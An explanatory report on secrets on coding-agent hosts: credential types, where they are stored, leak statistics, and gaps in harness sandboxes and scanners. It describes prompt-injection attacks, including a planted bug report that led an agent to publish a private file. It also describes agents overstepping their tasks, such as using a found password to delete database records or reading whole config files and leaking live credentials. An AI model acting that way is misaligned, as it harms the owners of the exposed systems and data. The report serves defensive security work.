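# Secrets and credentials on the machines that run coding agents: theft, lateral movement and cloud access

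## Credentials, coding agents and the machines they run on

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model connected to tools that let it read and write files, run commands and call other services. Its commands run on a machine or container called the agent host, which often holds credentials. A credential (or secret) is data, such as a password, API key, token or private key, that a system accepts as proof of who is asking. Developers need credentials to fetch private code, query a database or deploy software to a rented server, so the credentials are stored on the disk where the agent works. A program that can read files and use the network can also read a credential and use it or send it elsewhere, whether or not anyone intended that.

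For example, a developer might keep the code of a web shop in a project folder. One settings file in the folder holds the password to the shop's customer database, because the software needs it to start. The developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails.

### How a credential works

Authentication is the step in which a system establishes who is asking. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, describes it as a claimant proving possession and control of something tied to an account. The claimant can send the secret itself, as with most passwords, or use what NIST calls a challenge-response protocol. In this protocol, the server sends a fresh random value, the claimant's software combines it with a secret key, and the server checks the result. The software never sends the key, and an eavesdropper who records one answer cannot reuse it because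 the next challenge will be different.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a client uses simply by sending them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard for them. Anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it in any way that any other possessor can, without having to show that they also hold a cryptographic key. This is convenient because a program only has to attach a string of characters to each request, but nothing in a valid token shows the server whether the owner or a thief sent it.

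Most of the standard's safeguards aim to stop tokens being stolen or to limit what a thief can do with one. The standard requires clients to encrypt the connection and recommends that they keep tokens out of web addresses, which browsers and servers tend to log. It also recommends that issuers restrict each token to a named service and make it expire within an hour. Encryption offers only limited protection on an agent host, because a local program can read the token from a file or memory before it is encrypted.

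A private key can be stolen from a machine even if it is never sent over the network, and anyone with a copy of the key file can use it to answer authentication challenges. Some systems keep the key in a protected store from which software cannot easily copy it, and NIST's *Session Management* mentions this as a way to reduce theft by malware. A program on the machine may still be able to use the key through the store.

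Authorisation is a separate decision about what an identified requester may do. Web services report authentication and authorisation failures differently. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a server should answer an expired or revoked token with error 401, and a valid token that lacks the necessary permission with error 403. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the same distinction. Its credentials establish an identity, and separate policies determine which actions that identity can perform, on which resources and under what conditions.

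For the web shop, then, the damage from a leaked password depends on what its database account is allowed to do. If the account can only read the product list, that is all a thief can do with it. If it is the administrator's account, the thief can copy or delete every customer record. After a leak, defenders can cancel the credential, or leave it in place and cut the permissions behind it. AWS recommends the second option when someone must withdraw permissions in response to a security event.

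### What each kind opens, and for how long

Developers accumulate several kinds of credential, which differ a lot in what they give access to and how long they last. The figures below for tokens and SSH keys come from GitHub, the code-hosting service, and those for cloud keys come from AWS. Other providers set different limits.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| API key | An account at one service, for example a language-model provider | Typically until someone revokes it |
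| Personal access token | A user's GitHub account, or a chosen part of what it can reach | Older "classic" type: until someone revokes it. Newer "fine-grained" type: up to a year, or with no expiry |
| SSH key | A user's repositories; a "deploy key" opens a single repository | Until someone deletes it |
| OAuth access token | What a user or organisation has allowed an application to reach | From one hour to no fixed end, depending on the type of application |
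| Session token | A website or service where the user has already logged in | Until logout or a timeout |
| Cloud access key | Whatever the cloud account's policies allow that identity | Long-term keys: no expiry. Temporary ones: minutes to hours |

An API key is usually the simplest of these credentials, a bearer secret that identifies a customer's account. According to GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, an attacker who steals a key to a model provider can make authenticated requests, run up usage on the victim's bill, and keep access for as long as the key stays valid.

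Programs use personal access tokens to access GitHub on a person's behalf. SSH keys serve a similar purpose through challenge and response. The owner can protect the private key with a passphrase, which must be entered at each use unless the user has stored it to avoid the prompts.

OAuth lets a user authorize an application to act on their behalf without giving it their password. The application receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token. According to the draft guidance *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the access token gives access to a particular service, and the refresh token is used to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. On GitHub, one common type of access token lasts eight hours, while its refresh token lasts six months. A thief who steals both might therefore keep access long after the first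 eight hours.

A session token, typically a browser cookie, keeps a user logged in after they sign in with a password and any second factor. Someone who copies a valid session token can therefore often skip both. Newer designs tie the session to a key on one device, which makes a copied cookie useless on any other. Logging out doesn't always end access, because OAuth access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after the user's session has ended, according to NIST.

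Cloud keys deserve the most care, because one cloud account may contain servers, databases and file stores. A long-term AWS key consists of an identifier and a secret, and the client signs requests with the secret, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site. Anyone who copies both parts from a laptop can sign requests too, so a stolen key is as useful as a stolen bearer token, although it isn't strictly one.

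Short-lived credentials are still the exception. GitHub lists nine types of credential that programs can use, and describes only three of them as short-lived. It does revoke some credentials, such as personal access tokens that someone pushes to a public repository or that nobody uses for a year. The web shop's database password has no such safeguard and works until somebody changes it.

### How a coding agent works

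A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command.
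3. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

One user request can set off hundreds of these tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent fixes a failing test by running the tests, reading the error, searching for the relevant files without being told which to open, reading them, editing the code and running the tests again.

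An agent that reads a secret also copies it. If the agent prints the web shop's settings file to see how the test connects to the database, the password becomes part of the prompt. The harness sends the prompt to the machine where the model runs, which usually belongs to the model's provider. It sends the password again with every later step, at least until it shortens the conversation to save space. Claude Code also writes each message and tool result, including the password, to an unencrypted file on the local disk so that the user can resume the session.

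The loop also mixes instructions with data. The user's request, a source file and a stranger's bug report all reach the model as text in one prompt. Codex labels each piece with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the model still has to judge how to act on the text.

### Three kinds of host, and whose account the commands use

Every command runs under some account, and the operating system uses that account to determine what the command may access. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the permissions a program has simply because of the account it runs under. A coding agent's access therefore depends heavily on where it runs.

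On a developer's laptop, the agent's commands normally run under the developer's own account. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The agent can therefore reach the web shop's folder and potentially the developer's SSH keys, cloud keys and other projects. Claude Code adds its own rules. It needs permission to open files outside the project, and depending on the mode, either the user approves commands or a second model (a classifier) reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. These checks are part of the harness, so a command that gets past them has the developer's full rights unless a sandbox restricts it. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. Codex puts one around its own command tool, but Bolin points out that tools users add from other suppliers must provide their own protection.

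A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds, tests and deploys code when a repository changes. Teams run agents on these machines to review proposed changes or repair broken builds. Most GitHub-hosted runners are new virtual machines for each job, so an agent will not find files from earlier jobs, but it may well find credentials supplied for the current one, such as a key for deploying a web shop. GitHub also creates a token for each job, which expires when the job ends.

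Jobs on GitHub's runners use a service account with administrator rights. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, the account can act as administrator without a password on Linux and macOS, and Windows machines run as administrator. An administrator can read the memory of other programs, including secrets that the job meant for only one of them. OpenAI's *Codex action*, the package for running Codex on these runners, therefore removes administrator rights from the default user on Linux and macOS before it starts the agent. Teams can also run the agent under a separate account with few privileges. The security checklist in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* recommends limiting who can start the agent and cleaning up text from proposed changes and bug reports before the agent reads it, since outsiders may have written it.

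A hosted sandbox is a temporary environment in a provider's cloud. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which each task gets its own sandbox with a snapshot of the files, limits on network access and a quota of computing resources. Commands run under an account inside the sandbox, not the developer's login, so the keys in the developer's home folder are absent. The agent can still read any secrets that the developer or the organisation copies in. If the web shop's settings file is in the repository, the snapshot will include the database password, so the agent can read it as it could on the laptop.

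### Exposure, exfiltration, misuse and lateral movement

People often say "leak" for several different events, which call for different responses.

Exposure means that someone or something that did not need a secret can now read it. When the agent prints the settings file to investigate a test unrelated to the database, it exposes the password, even if nobody ever uses it. Exfiltration means that a secret or private file has left the organisation's control, for example when a program on the laptop sends the settings file to a stranger's server. The prompt that carries the password to the model's provider is a borderline case. The organisation chose that provider and presumably has a contract with it, so exposure seems the better word, but a security team might still want to change the password.

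A person or program misuses a credential by using it for a purpose its owner did not authorise, whether or not the credential leaves the machine. For example, a coding agent might use a password on a laptop to connect to the live customer database and delete records so that a test passes. A tool that watches outgoing traffic for stolen passwords would find nothing, because the password never left the laptop.

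GitGuardian describes a July 2026 case in which researchers at the security firm Noma Labs exfiltrated a private file without obtaining a credential. They wrote a bug report in a public repository, and an agent that read it fetched the file from a private repository and posted the contents as a public comment. The researchers got the agent to misuse access it already had. The attack needed an agent that could read both strangers' text and private repositories, so giving the agent access to only the public repository would have stopped it.

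Lateral movement is the use of access to one system to gain access to another. If the shop's database contains a cloud key that another program left there, a thief with the database password can read the key and use it to open the company's file store. The blast radius of a set of credentials is everything a thief can reach with them, directly or through such further steps. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack with a large blast radius, in which foreign actors stole a key that a technology vendor used to sign tokens. Because the vendor's systems didn't properly check which tokens the key was valid for, the attackers could forge tokens for other systems, and they took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A password in a project folder will usually give access to far less, but few developers could say offhand how much.

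### Four sources of harm

The same database password can get into trouble in four quite different ways:

- By accident. The agent copies the password into a log or into code that the developer then publishes. Nobody intended any harm.
- Through hidden instructions. An attacker places text where the model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction, and the agent sends the password away. This is prompt injection.
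- Through malicious software. The developer or the agent installs a corrupted software package, and the package reads the settings file itself. It needs no help from the model, only an account that can open the file.
- Through an agent that exceeds its task. No attacker is involved, and the agent finds the password and uses it on the live database because that looks like a way to finish the job.

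A defence against one of these may do nothing about another. Even if a filter caught every hidden instruction, the corrupted package could still read the file. An approval prompt might stop the agent from accessing the live database, but it won't protect a password that is already in a log. Taking the password out of the folder helps in all four cases, as long as the test can run without it.

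## What secrets and private code an agent can reach

Even if the developer removed the database password from the web shop's folder, a coding agent could usually still read the SSH keys, cloud keys and saved logins elsewhere on the laptop, because of how operating systems decide which programs may open which files.

### Why an agent can read what the developer can

When a program on Linux or macOS asks to open a file, it supplies the file's name and the kind of access it wants, but no password or other proof that it should have the file. The operating system checks the file's permissions against the account the program runs under, then opens the file or returns an error. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes such ambient authority as "exercised, but not selected, by its user" and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself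 for the right people.

File permissions can stop other users of a laptop from reading the developer's SSH key, but not an agent that runs under the developer's own account. Miller and colleagues argued for capability systems, in which a user can start a program with only the part of their own access that it needs. A developer could then give an agent the web shop's folder and nothing else. On an ordinary laptop, a similar result requires setting up a separate account or a sandbox.

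An agent also passes its access on to every program it starts, and those programs pass it on in turn. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent harnesses, describes how these programs inherit cloud keys and model-provider keys because the harness didn't remove them first. The same applies to skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Many agent frameworks run the scripts directly on the user's machine, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), so a skill can read settings files and cloud credentials without anyone approving its access to each one.

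Ambient authority causes a further problem when a program acts for more than one party. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy called such a program a confused deputy if someone can trick it into using its authority on their behalf. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies the idea to coding agents, where the two parties are the developer and whoever wrote the file or tool description that the agent read last. The operating system cannot tell the two parties apart because every command runs under the developer's account.

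The agent can't open another account's files unless the developer can, and an SSH key is of little use to it if the key has a passphrase that it can't obtain. The harness can restrict access further, but may not do so by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox for commands is off by default, and after a user turns it on, commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to write their own. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that lets users limit commands to the project and basic system files, and also block access to the project's settings files.

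### Where the secrets lie

Most of the credentials in the places below are copies that tools need to work and have saved for reuse. Few developers would choose to keep credentials in all of these places.

| Place | What it may hold | How the secret gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Cloud keys, model API keys, access tokens | A startup file or a CI job sets them |
| `.env` files in project folders | Database passwords, API keys | The project's software reads them when it starts |
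| Cloud and SSH folders | Cloud access keys, private SSH keys | Command-line tools look for them there |
| Shell history | Passwords and tokens | The developer typed them as part of a command |
| Editor and agent settings | Keys to model providers and other services | The user entered them during setup |
| MCP configuration files | API keys, database logins | The agent needs them to start its outside tools |
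| Cached logins | OAuth tokens, personal access tokens | A tool saves them after the user logs in |
| Build output | Copies of any of the above | A build includes a settings file or prints a variable |

Environment variables are named values that the operating system keeps for each running program. They are especially exposed because a new program normally receives a copy of them when it starts, while the other places are ordinary files that it would have to find on the disk. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what a coding agent typically inherits: an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. If their permissions allow it, the agent could use these to change the company's code, run up costs in its cloud account and publish software in its name.

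Developers can easily overlook cached logins because they never handle the token themselves. GitHub's command-line tool, for instance, can save a token in a settings file in the home folder. Agents add more places where secrets can be stored. Claude Code keeps a credential store in its settings folder, in addition to its unencrypted session records.

GitGuardian (2026) compared a worm that spread through npm packages in August 2026 with an earlier version of the same malware. The list of places it searched for secrets had grown from 189 to 469 across Linux, Windows and macOS combined. The new entries included settings for the agents Cursor, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini, along with cloud tools, build systems and cryptocurrency wallets. The earlier version searched only the current user's home folder, while the new one tried to search every user's folder if it had permission. The list is a fair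 guide to where thieves expect to find secrets, though no single machine would have them in all 469 places.

Credentials can also end up in build output such as container images, which developers often use to package a program with the files it needs to run. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined images on servers that their owners had left open to the internet by mistake. It found that 18% of the images contained secrets, and 15% of those secrets still worked. Among cloud credentials, 60% still worked, compared with 47% of those in source code on similarly exposed servers. An agent that opens an old image while investigating a failed build could therefore find a working credential that no longer appears in the current code.

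An inventory of files will also miss some credentials. A machine rented from a cloud provider may have no key on its disk but still be able to request one from the provider over the network.

### How many secrets a machine holds

The largest count of secrets on real machines comes from data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through npm packages on 24 November 2025. It collected secrets from the machines that installed the packages and published what it found in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of these repositories. The worm's search tool had flagged about 339,000 different secrets, but many were false alarms, including some supposed credentials from code the worm had brought with it.

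After filtering the data with its own detection software, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the unique secrets, or 11%, still worked when the company tested them. More probably worked at the time of the theft, because some owners had revoked theirs before the test. GitGuardian also can't test many passwords, private keys and custom tokens automatically, so a secret it did not confirm may still work.

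GitHub tokens made up 1,071 of the working secrets, partly because the worm needed one to publish its results. Each repository that GitGuardian examined therefore contained at least one, so the count is a poor guide to the mix of credentials on an ordinary laptop.

The number of secrets varied widely between machines. The figures below come from the chart in GitGuardian's online edition of the report, with its eleven bars combined into four groups.

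| Secrets on the machine | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 3,869 | 56% |
| 10 to 50 | 1,897 | 27% |
| 50 to 100 | 772 | 11% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 6% |

The chart in the GitGuardian report shows that 44% of machines had more than ten secrets, but the report's text gives about 30%. Other publications have repeated one figure or the other, though only 44% matches the bars in the chart.

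In the chart, "more than ten secrets" probably doesn't mean more than ten different credentials. If every machine held only the minimum number of secrets for its bar, the total would be about 126,000, nearly four times the number of unique secrets in the dataset. The chart must therefore count repeated copies on one machine, the same secret on several machines, or both. GitGuardian writes that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as startup files, build output, editor settings and tool caches. In its original analysis, it mentions eight locations but doesn't say they were all on one machine, so some of the copies may well come from different machines that shared a credential. Either way, deleting a password from one file may leave several other copies that an agent can read.

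GitGuardian counted 59% of the machines as CI runners, although it presents these numbers as a measure of developer workstations. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), from another security company, Wiz, attributed only 23% of infections to developers' machines. It used about 24,000 files in which the worm had recorded details of the infected system, and only about half of those files were unique. The two companies' figures may differ because a CI system can start a fresh machine for every job and so appear many times in a count of infections. The chart combines laptops and runners, so it can't show how many secrets a typical laptop holds.

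A sample of infected machines is also biased. It includes only machines that installed an infected package during a short period, and Wiz traced over 60% of infections to two packages. The sample therefore mostly covers JavaScript projects and the systems that build them. Developers who work in other languages, or whose companies delay new package versions, may keep more or fewer secrets.

Other flaws in the data probably make the counts too low for the machines the worm infected. According to GitGuardian, the worm's search of local files ran in only about two-thirds of cases, and the part meant to collect cloud secrets almost always returned nothing. The worm also didn't search agents' memory folders or editor caches. Accounting for these gaps wouldn't correct for any bias in which machines were infected.

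In early tests of a product that searches developers' computers, GitGuardian found an average of 150 secrets per laptop, with thousands on some. Infection was not the reason these laptops were included, but companies that volunteer to test a secret-finding product may not be typical either. A few laptops with thousands of secrets can also raise the average well above what most developers have. GitGuardian sells this product, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The average of 150 therefore deserves more caution than GitGuardian's claim that many machines hold dozens of copies, which is credible because it rests on data that the worm made public and Wiz also examined.

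### Keys in MCP configuration files

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the agent actions such as querying a database or searching the web. The agent's configuration file lists the servers to use and, for each local server, the command that starts it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the official documentation's warning that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". Installing one therefore gives another program the same ambient authority as the agent.

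Most servers also need a credential for the service behind them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The simplest way to supply a fixed key is to write it into the configuration file, and many setup guides show this. Some of the examples GitGuardian found put the key in the command that starts the server, and others include a full database address with the username and password.

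These files are in predictable places. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each keep one in the user's home folder, according to Canale and Soulis, and many agents also read one from the project folder. A key in the project file is more likely to be published by accident, because a developer may upload it to GitHub with the rest of the project.

In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it detected them. Google API keys were the most common working type, at 19%, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%. The other three types in the top five were keys to web-search and web-scraping services. A stolen search key mostly lets a thief run up the owner's bill, but a database login may let them read or change customer records.

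The count covers only published files, so it doesn't measure how many keys agents can reach on private machines. That number is probably far higher. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. If most of those servers need a credential, as in Ganesan's figures, many developers have probably stored one for their agent to use.

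GitGuardian advises developers to remove keys from these files and supply them through environment variables from a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials centrally. This makes it much harder to publish a key by accident, but it gives less protection against the agent, because a program the agent starts may inherit the variable.

### Private code as a source of further secrets

Companies usually treat private code as intellectual property, and a thief might want it for that reason or because it can contain credentials for other systems. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret, meaning a credential written directly into the files, in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones.

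Some of the gap between public and internal repositories may reflect the kind of project rather than how careful its developers are. Public GitHub includes many exercises and hobby projects that never connect to anything worth protecting, while a company's repositories are more likely to contain software that does. The cause matters less to a defender than the fact that about one internal repository in three contains a secret that anyone with a copy can read.

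GitGuardian's explanation is that teams are less careful when they expect only colleagues to see their code, so they leave a password in place and plan to remove it later. Even after they remove it from the current file, an agent with a full copy of the repository can usually read it in earlier versions. GitGuardian also says the secrets in internal code tend to be valuable ones, such as credentials for databases, cloud resources and the systems that deploy software.

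Private code also shows how an organisation's systems connect. In the web shop's repository, one file might name the database server, another the cloud account the shop runs in, and a third the steps for putting a new version online. A thief who already has a password can learn from these details where to use it and what else might be nearby, even though none of them is a credential. GitGuardian found references to internal database servers and other non-public systems in the exposed code and images it searched.

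A breach at the software company Red Hat shows how much private repositories can reveal. GitGuardian reports that in October 2025 a group calling itself Crimson Collective copied 570 gigabytes of data from 28,000 repositories on a server used by Red Hat's consultants. The data concerned about 800 client organisations and included API keys, database credentials, network settings and descriptions of the clients' systems. The attackers claimed to have used the credentials to enter clients' systems. The group needed access to only one server because the consultants had stored so many clients' secrets there. If the consultants had removed the credentials from the repositories and revoked them after each project, the thieves would have obtained descriptions of the systems but no working credentials.

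A coding agent on a consultant's laptop could have similar reach, since it can use the consultant's login to download any repository the consultant can open. The Noma Labs researchers used this kind of access in July 2026, when they got an agent to publish a file from a private repository.

The agent may also be able to read the team's conversations if the developer has connected it to a chat or ticket system through MCP. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, often because somebody had pasted it there while fixing an urgent problem. GitGuardian rated 57% of these incidents as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code. In 4% of incidents, the secret appeared in both code and these tools, so a team that searches only its repositories will miss many of the credentials a connected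 agent can read.

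## How agents expose secrets when nobody is attacking

A coding agent can read a secret for a good reason and still leave copies of it in several places. Suppose the web shop's test fails because it can't connect to the database. The agent opens the settings file to check the server's address, and the password on the next line enters the model's context (the growing prompt). With Claude Code, the password also enters the session record on disk.

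The agent's next steps can create more copies of the password. If it tests the connection itself, it may write the password into a command. Other programs on the machine can often read the arguments of a running command, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* points out, and the harness may log them. If the test prints its settings when it fails, the password ends up in the test log, which colleagues may be able to read if the test ran on a CI runner. If the agent writes the password into the test and commits the change, everyone who can download the repository gets a copy.

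The password can also return in later sessions if it is saved in a file of instructions or notes, which many agents load at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* found model-provider keys, payment keys and database logins in such files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in the project's other documentation, which suggests that someone had put it in the file for the agent.

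Few teams could find and delete all these copies. Changing the password makes every one of them useless.

### What counts as exposure

Whether a secret has been exposed depends on who needed to read it, and that is hard to settle in three common situations.

The first is a secret that goes only to the model's provider. This is exposure even if the provider handles the password properly, because the model usually doesn't need the password and can find the fault from the error message and the names of the settings. Sending the password would not count as exposure if the developer had asked why that particular password broke the database address, because the model would then need it to answer.

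A secret in a local transcript is a less clear case, but on an ordinary laptop it still counts as mild exposure. If only the developer's account can open the transcript, no new person can read the secret, but other programs running under that account can, including an agent working on an unrelated project. The transcript may also survive after the developer has moved the original secret somewhere safer. The exposure is worse if the file's permissions let other accounts read it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a settings file for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, that any user of the same Mac could read, including any keys in it.

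Every colleague, CI runner and agent with access to a private repository can read a secret stored in it, and most of them don't need it. If somebody later makes the repository public without cleaning its history, the secret becomes public too. NHIMG, which offers training on securing machine credentials, says "Privacy is not a security control," but that goes too far, since a private repository does keep most thieves out.

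### Leaks in packaged skills

The most detailed study of accidental leaks, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 agent skills, a tenth of the 170,226 that the marketplace SkillsMP had listed by 12 February 2026.

The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs that it mishandled credentials, such as a token passed to a print statement. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, marked so they could trace any leak to its source. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile text planted in the material it read. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907, mostly because the skill had sent a credential only where its description said it would.

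That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The researchers judged 83 to be malicious and 437 to be merely careless. The careless ones contained 1,371 separate problems:

| Pattern | Where the secret ends up | Problems | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Printed output, debugging logs, replies from services | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | The skill's own code, documentation or settings | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
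| Insecure storage | Command arguments and web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files and caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

Printing a secret is riskier when an agent runs the script, because the harness adds the output to the model's context. When a developer prints a token while debugging, it normally appears only in their own terminal. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token.

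Only 200 skills, about 1.2% of the sample, leaked repeatedly with no attacker involved. The other 237 of the 437 careless skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the researchers counted them because the hostile text got a credential out. The paper also states that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with those 237. The count of 200 may be too low, though, because a hardcoded key is readable whether or not anyone runs the skill. The code analysis also covered only Python and JavaScript, and it lost track of a secret once the code copied it to another variable.

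The researchers also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the hardcoded cases, and concluded that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. To support that, they would need the same figure for skills without hardcoded keys, which might be just as high, since people who write skills for agents presumably use agents a lot.

After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control. A developer who deletes a key from the original can't delete it from the forks, but can still revoke it.

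### Do AI-assisted commits leak more?

On public GitHub in 2025, GitGuardian found secrets in about 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code and in 1.5% of all commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. An earlier GitGuardian comparison, cited in Gus's *AI Agents Don't Understand Secrets. That's Your Problem*, found leaks in 6.4% of repositories where GitHub Copilot was active and in 4.6% of repositories overall. These rates are per repository, so they can't be compared directly with the per-commit rates.

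The tool may well cause some of the gap. An agent told to make a program work may put a key straight into the code, and a developer who skims a long change may not notice.

Newer users are another possible explanation. The number of publicly active developers on GitHub grew by 33% in 2025, twice the usual rate, according to GitGuardian, and beginners may not know to keep keys out of code. But beginners also contribute to the 1.5% baseline, so they can explain the gap only if they make up a larger share of Claude Code's users than of developers in general, which the growth figure doesn't show.

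The kind of project also matters, because people who code with an agent may be more likely to build software that needs keys for AI services. GitGuardian found that leaked credentials for these services rose by 81% in 2025, to about 1.28 million. Commit size matters as well. If assisted commits contain twice as many lines as others, the same leak rate per line would produce roughly the gap that GitGuardian measured.

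GitGuardian itself warns against reading the difference as "a simple tool failure", because developers remain in control. A fairer test would compare leaks per line of code in the same developers' work with and without the agent. Until someone does that, the figures are a good reason to check assisted commits closely but weak evidence that the agent causes the extra leaks.

### Approved commands that keep their passwords

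Claude Code's design clearly contributes to one type of leak. When it asks permission to run a command, the user can approve the command permanently. Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project's `.claude` folder.

Individual developers noticed this problem first. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes finding 37 plaintext credentials during a routine clean-up. A security specialist writing for ironPeak discovered that they had committed a similar file, which contained database passwords and API keys.

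In *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, the security company Lakera reports that it inspected about 46,500 new or updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. In 33 of those packages, or about one in 13, the file contained credentials, including tokens for publishing packages to npm.

The second count comes from Apiiro, another security company, which searched public GitHub repositories and published its results in November 2026. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, of which 1,122, or about one in 93, contained a real secret. Lakera's higher rate is based on only 33 files and includes test logins, so the difference may not mean much. Including older versions of files, shared settings and agent transcripts, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude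 Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Apiiro did not try to use them, so nobody knows how many still worked.

Secrets build up in the file as people use the agent. KIberblick reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, which suggests that the harness is the cause. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default. In 539 of the affected repositories, a commit that Claude had co-authored changed the file.

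Still, 2,539 secrets is a small number compared with the 28.6 million new ones GitGuardian detected on public GitHub in 2025, so saved commands probably explain little of the higher leak rate in Claude Code's commits.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on the discussion site Hacker News that the team was considering a simple scan for secrets, but gave no date. In the meantime, developers can avoid the problem by approving a general pattern instead of an exact command, or by having the command refer to an environment variable, so that the saved rule contains the variable's name instead of the password.

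### An agent that kept reading whole files

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article of 22 November, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked live production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The account appears to come from NordLayer, a security vendor named in the article's tags.

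The story relies partly on the agent's own admission, which is weak evidence because a model can produce a convincing but wrong explanation of its behaviour. A log of the files it opened would be better evidence. The basic event is still easy to believe, because it needs only an agent with access to the files and a task that gives it a reason to look.

A warning in one session may have no effect in the next, since an agent typically starts each session without the previous conversation. A rule in the harness or sandbox that blocked those files would have applied in all ten sessions. A tool that showed the agent the settings' names but not their values might also have let it finish the review.

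### What ignore files, scanners and redaction miss

Git's and npm's ignore files don't stop an agent from reading the files they list. Git, the system that records a project's history, uses its ignore file to decide which files to leave out of a commit, and npm uses its own to decide which files to leave out when publishing.

Claude Code adds its local settings file to an ignore list on the developer's computer, but that list isn't copied with the project. According to KIberblick, the protection can fail when a colleague copies the project to another machine, or when the folder is only later made a Git repository. It also fails if someone has already committed the file, because Git keeps recording changes to files it tracks. Lakera recommends excluding the whole `.claude` folder from npm packages.

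That is harder in a shared repository because, as a reader of TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* pointed out, the folder can also hold automatic checks that the whole team needs. Apiiro found secrets in 298 copies of the shared settings file, which teams commit on purpose.

Secret scanners search text for credentials, ideally before a commit leaves the developer's machine. They work best on keys with a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix. A database password can be any word, so a scanner may not flag it in the middle of a command. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, or 19%. Teams can search for more general patterns, but these produce most of the false alarms, according to the Australian Cyber Conference talk *How AI agents are leaking your secrets* (2026).

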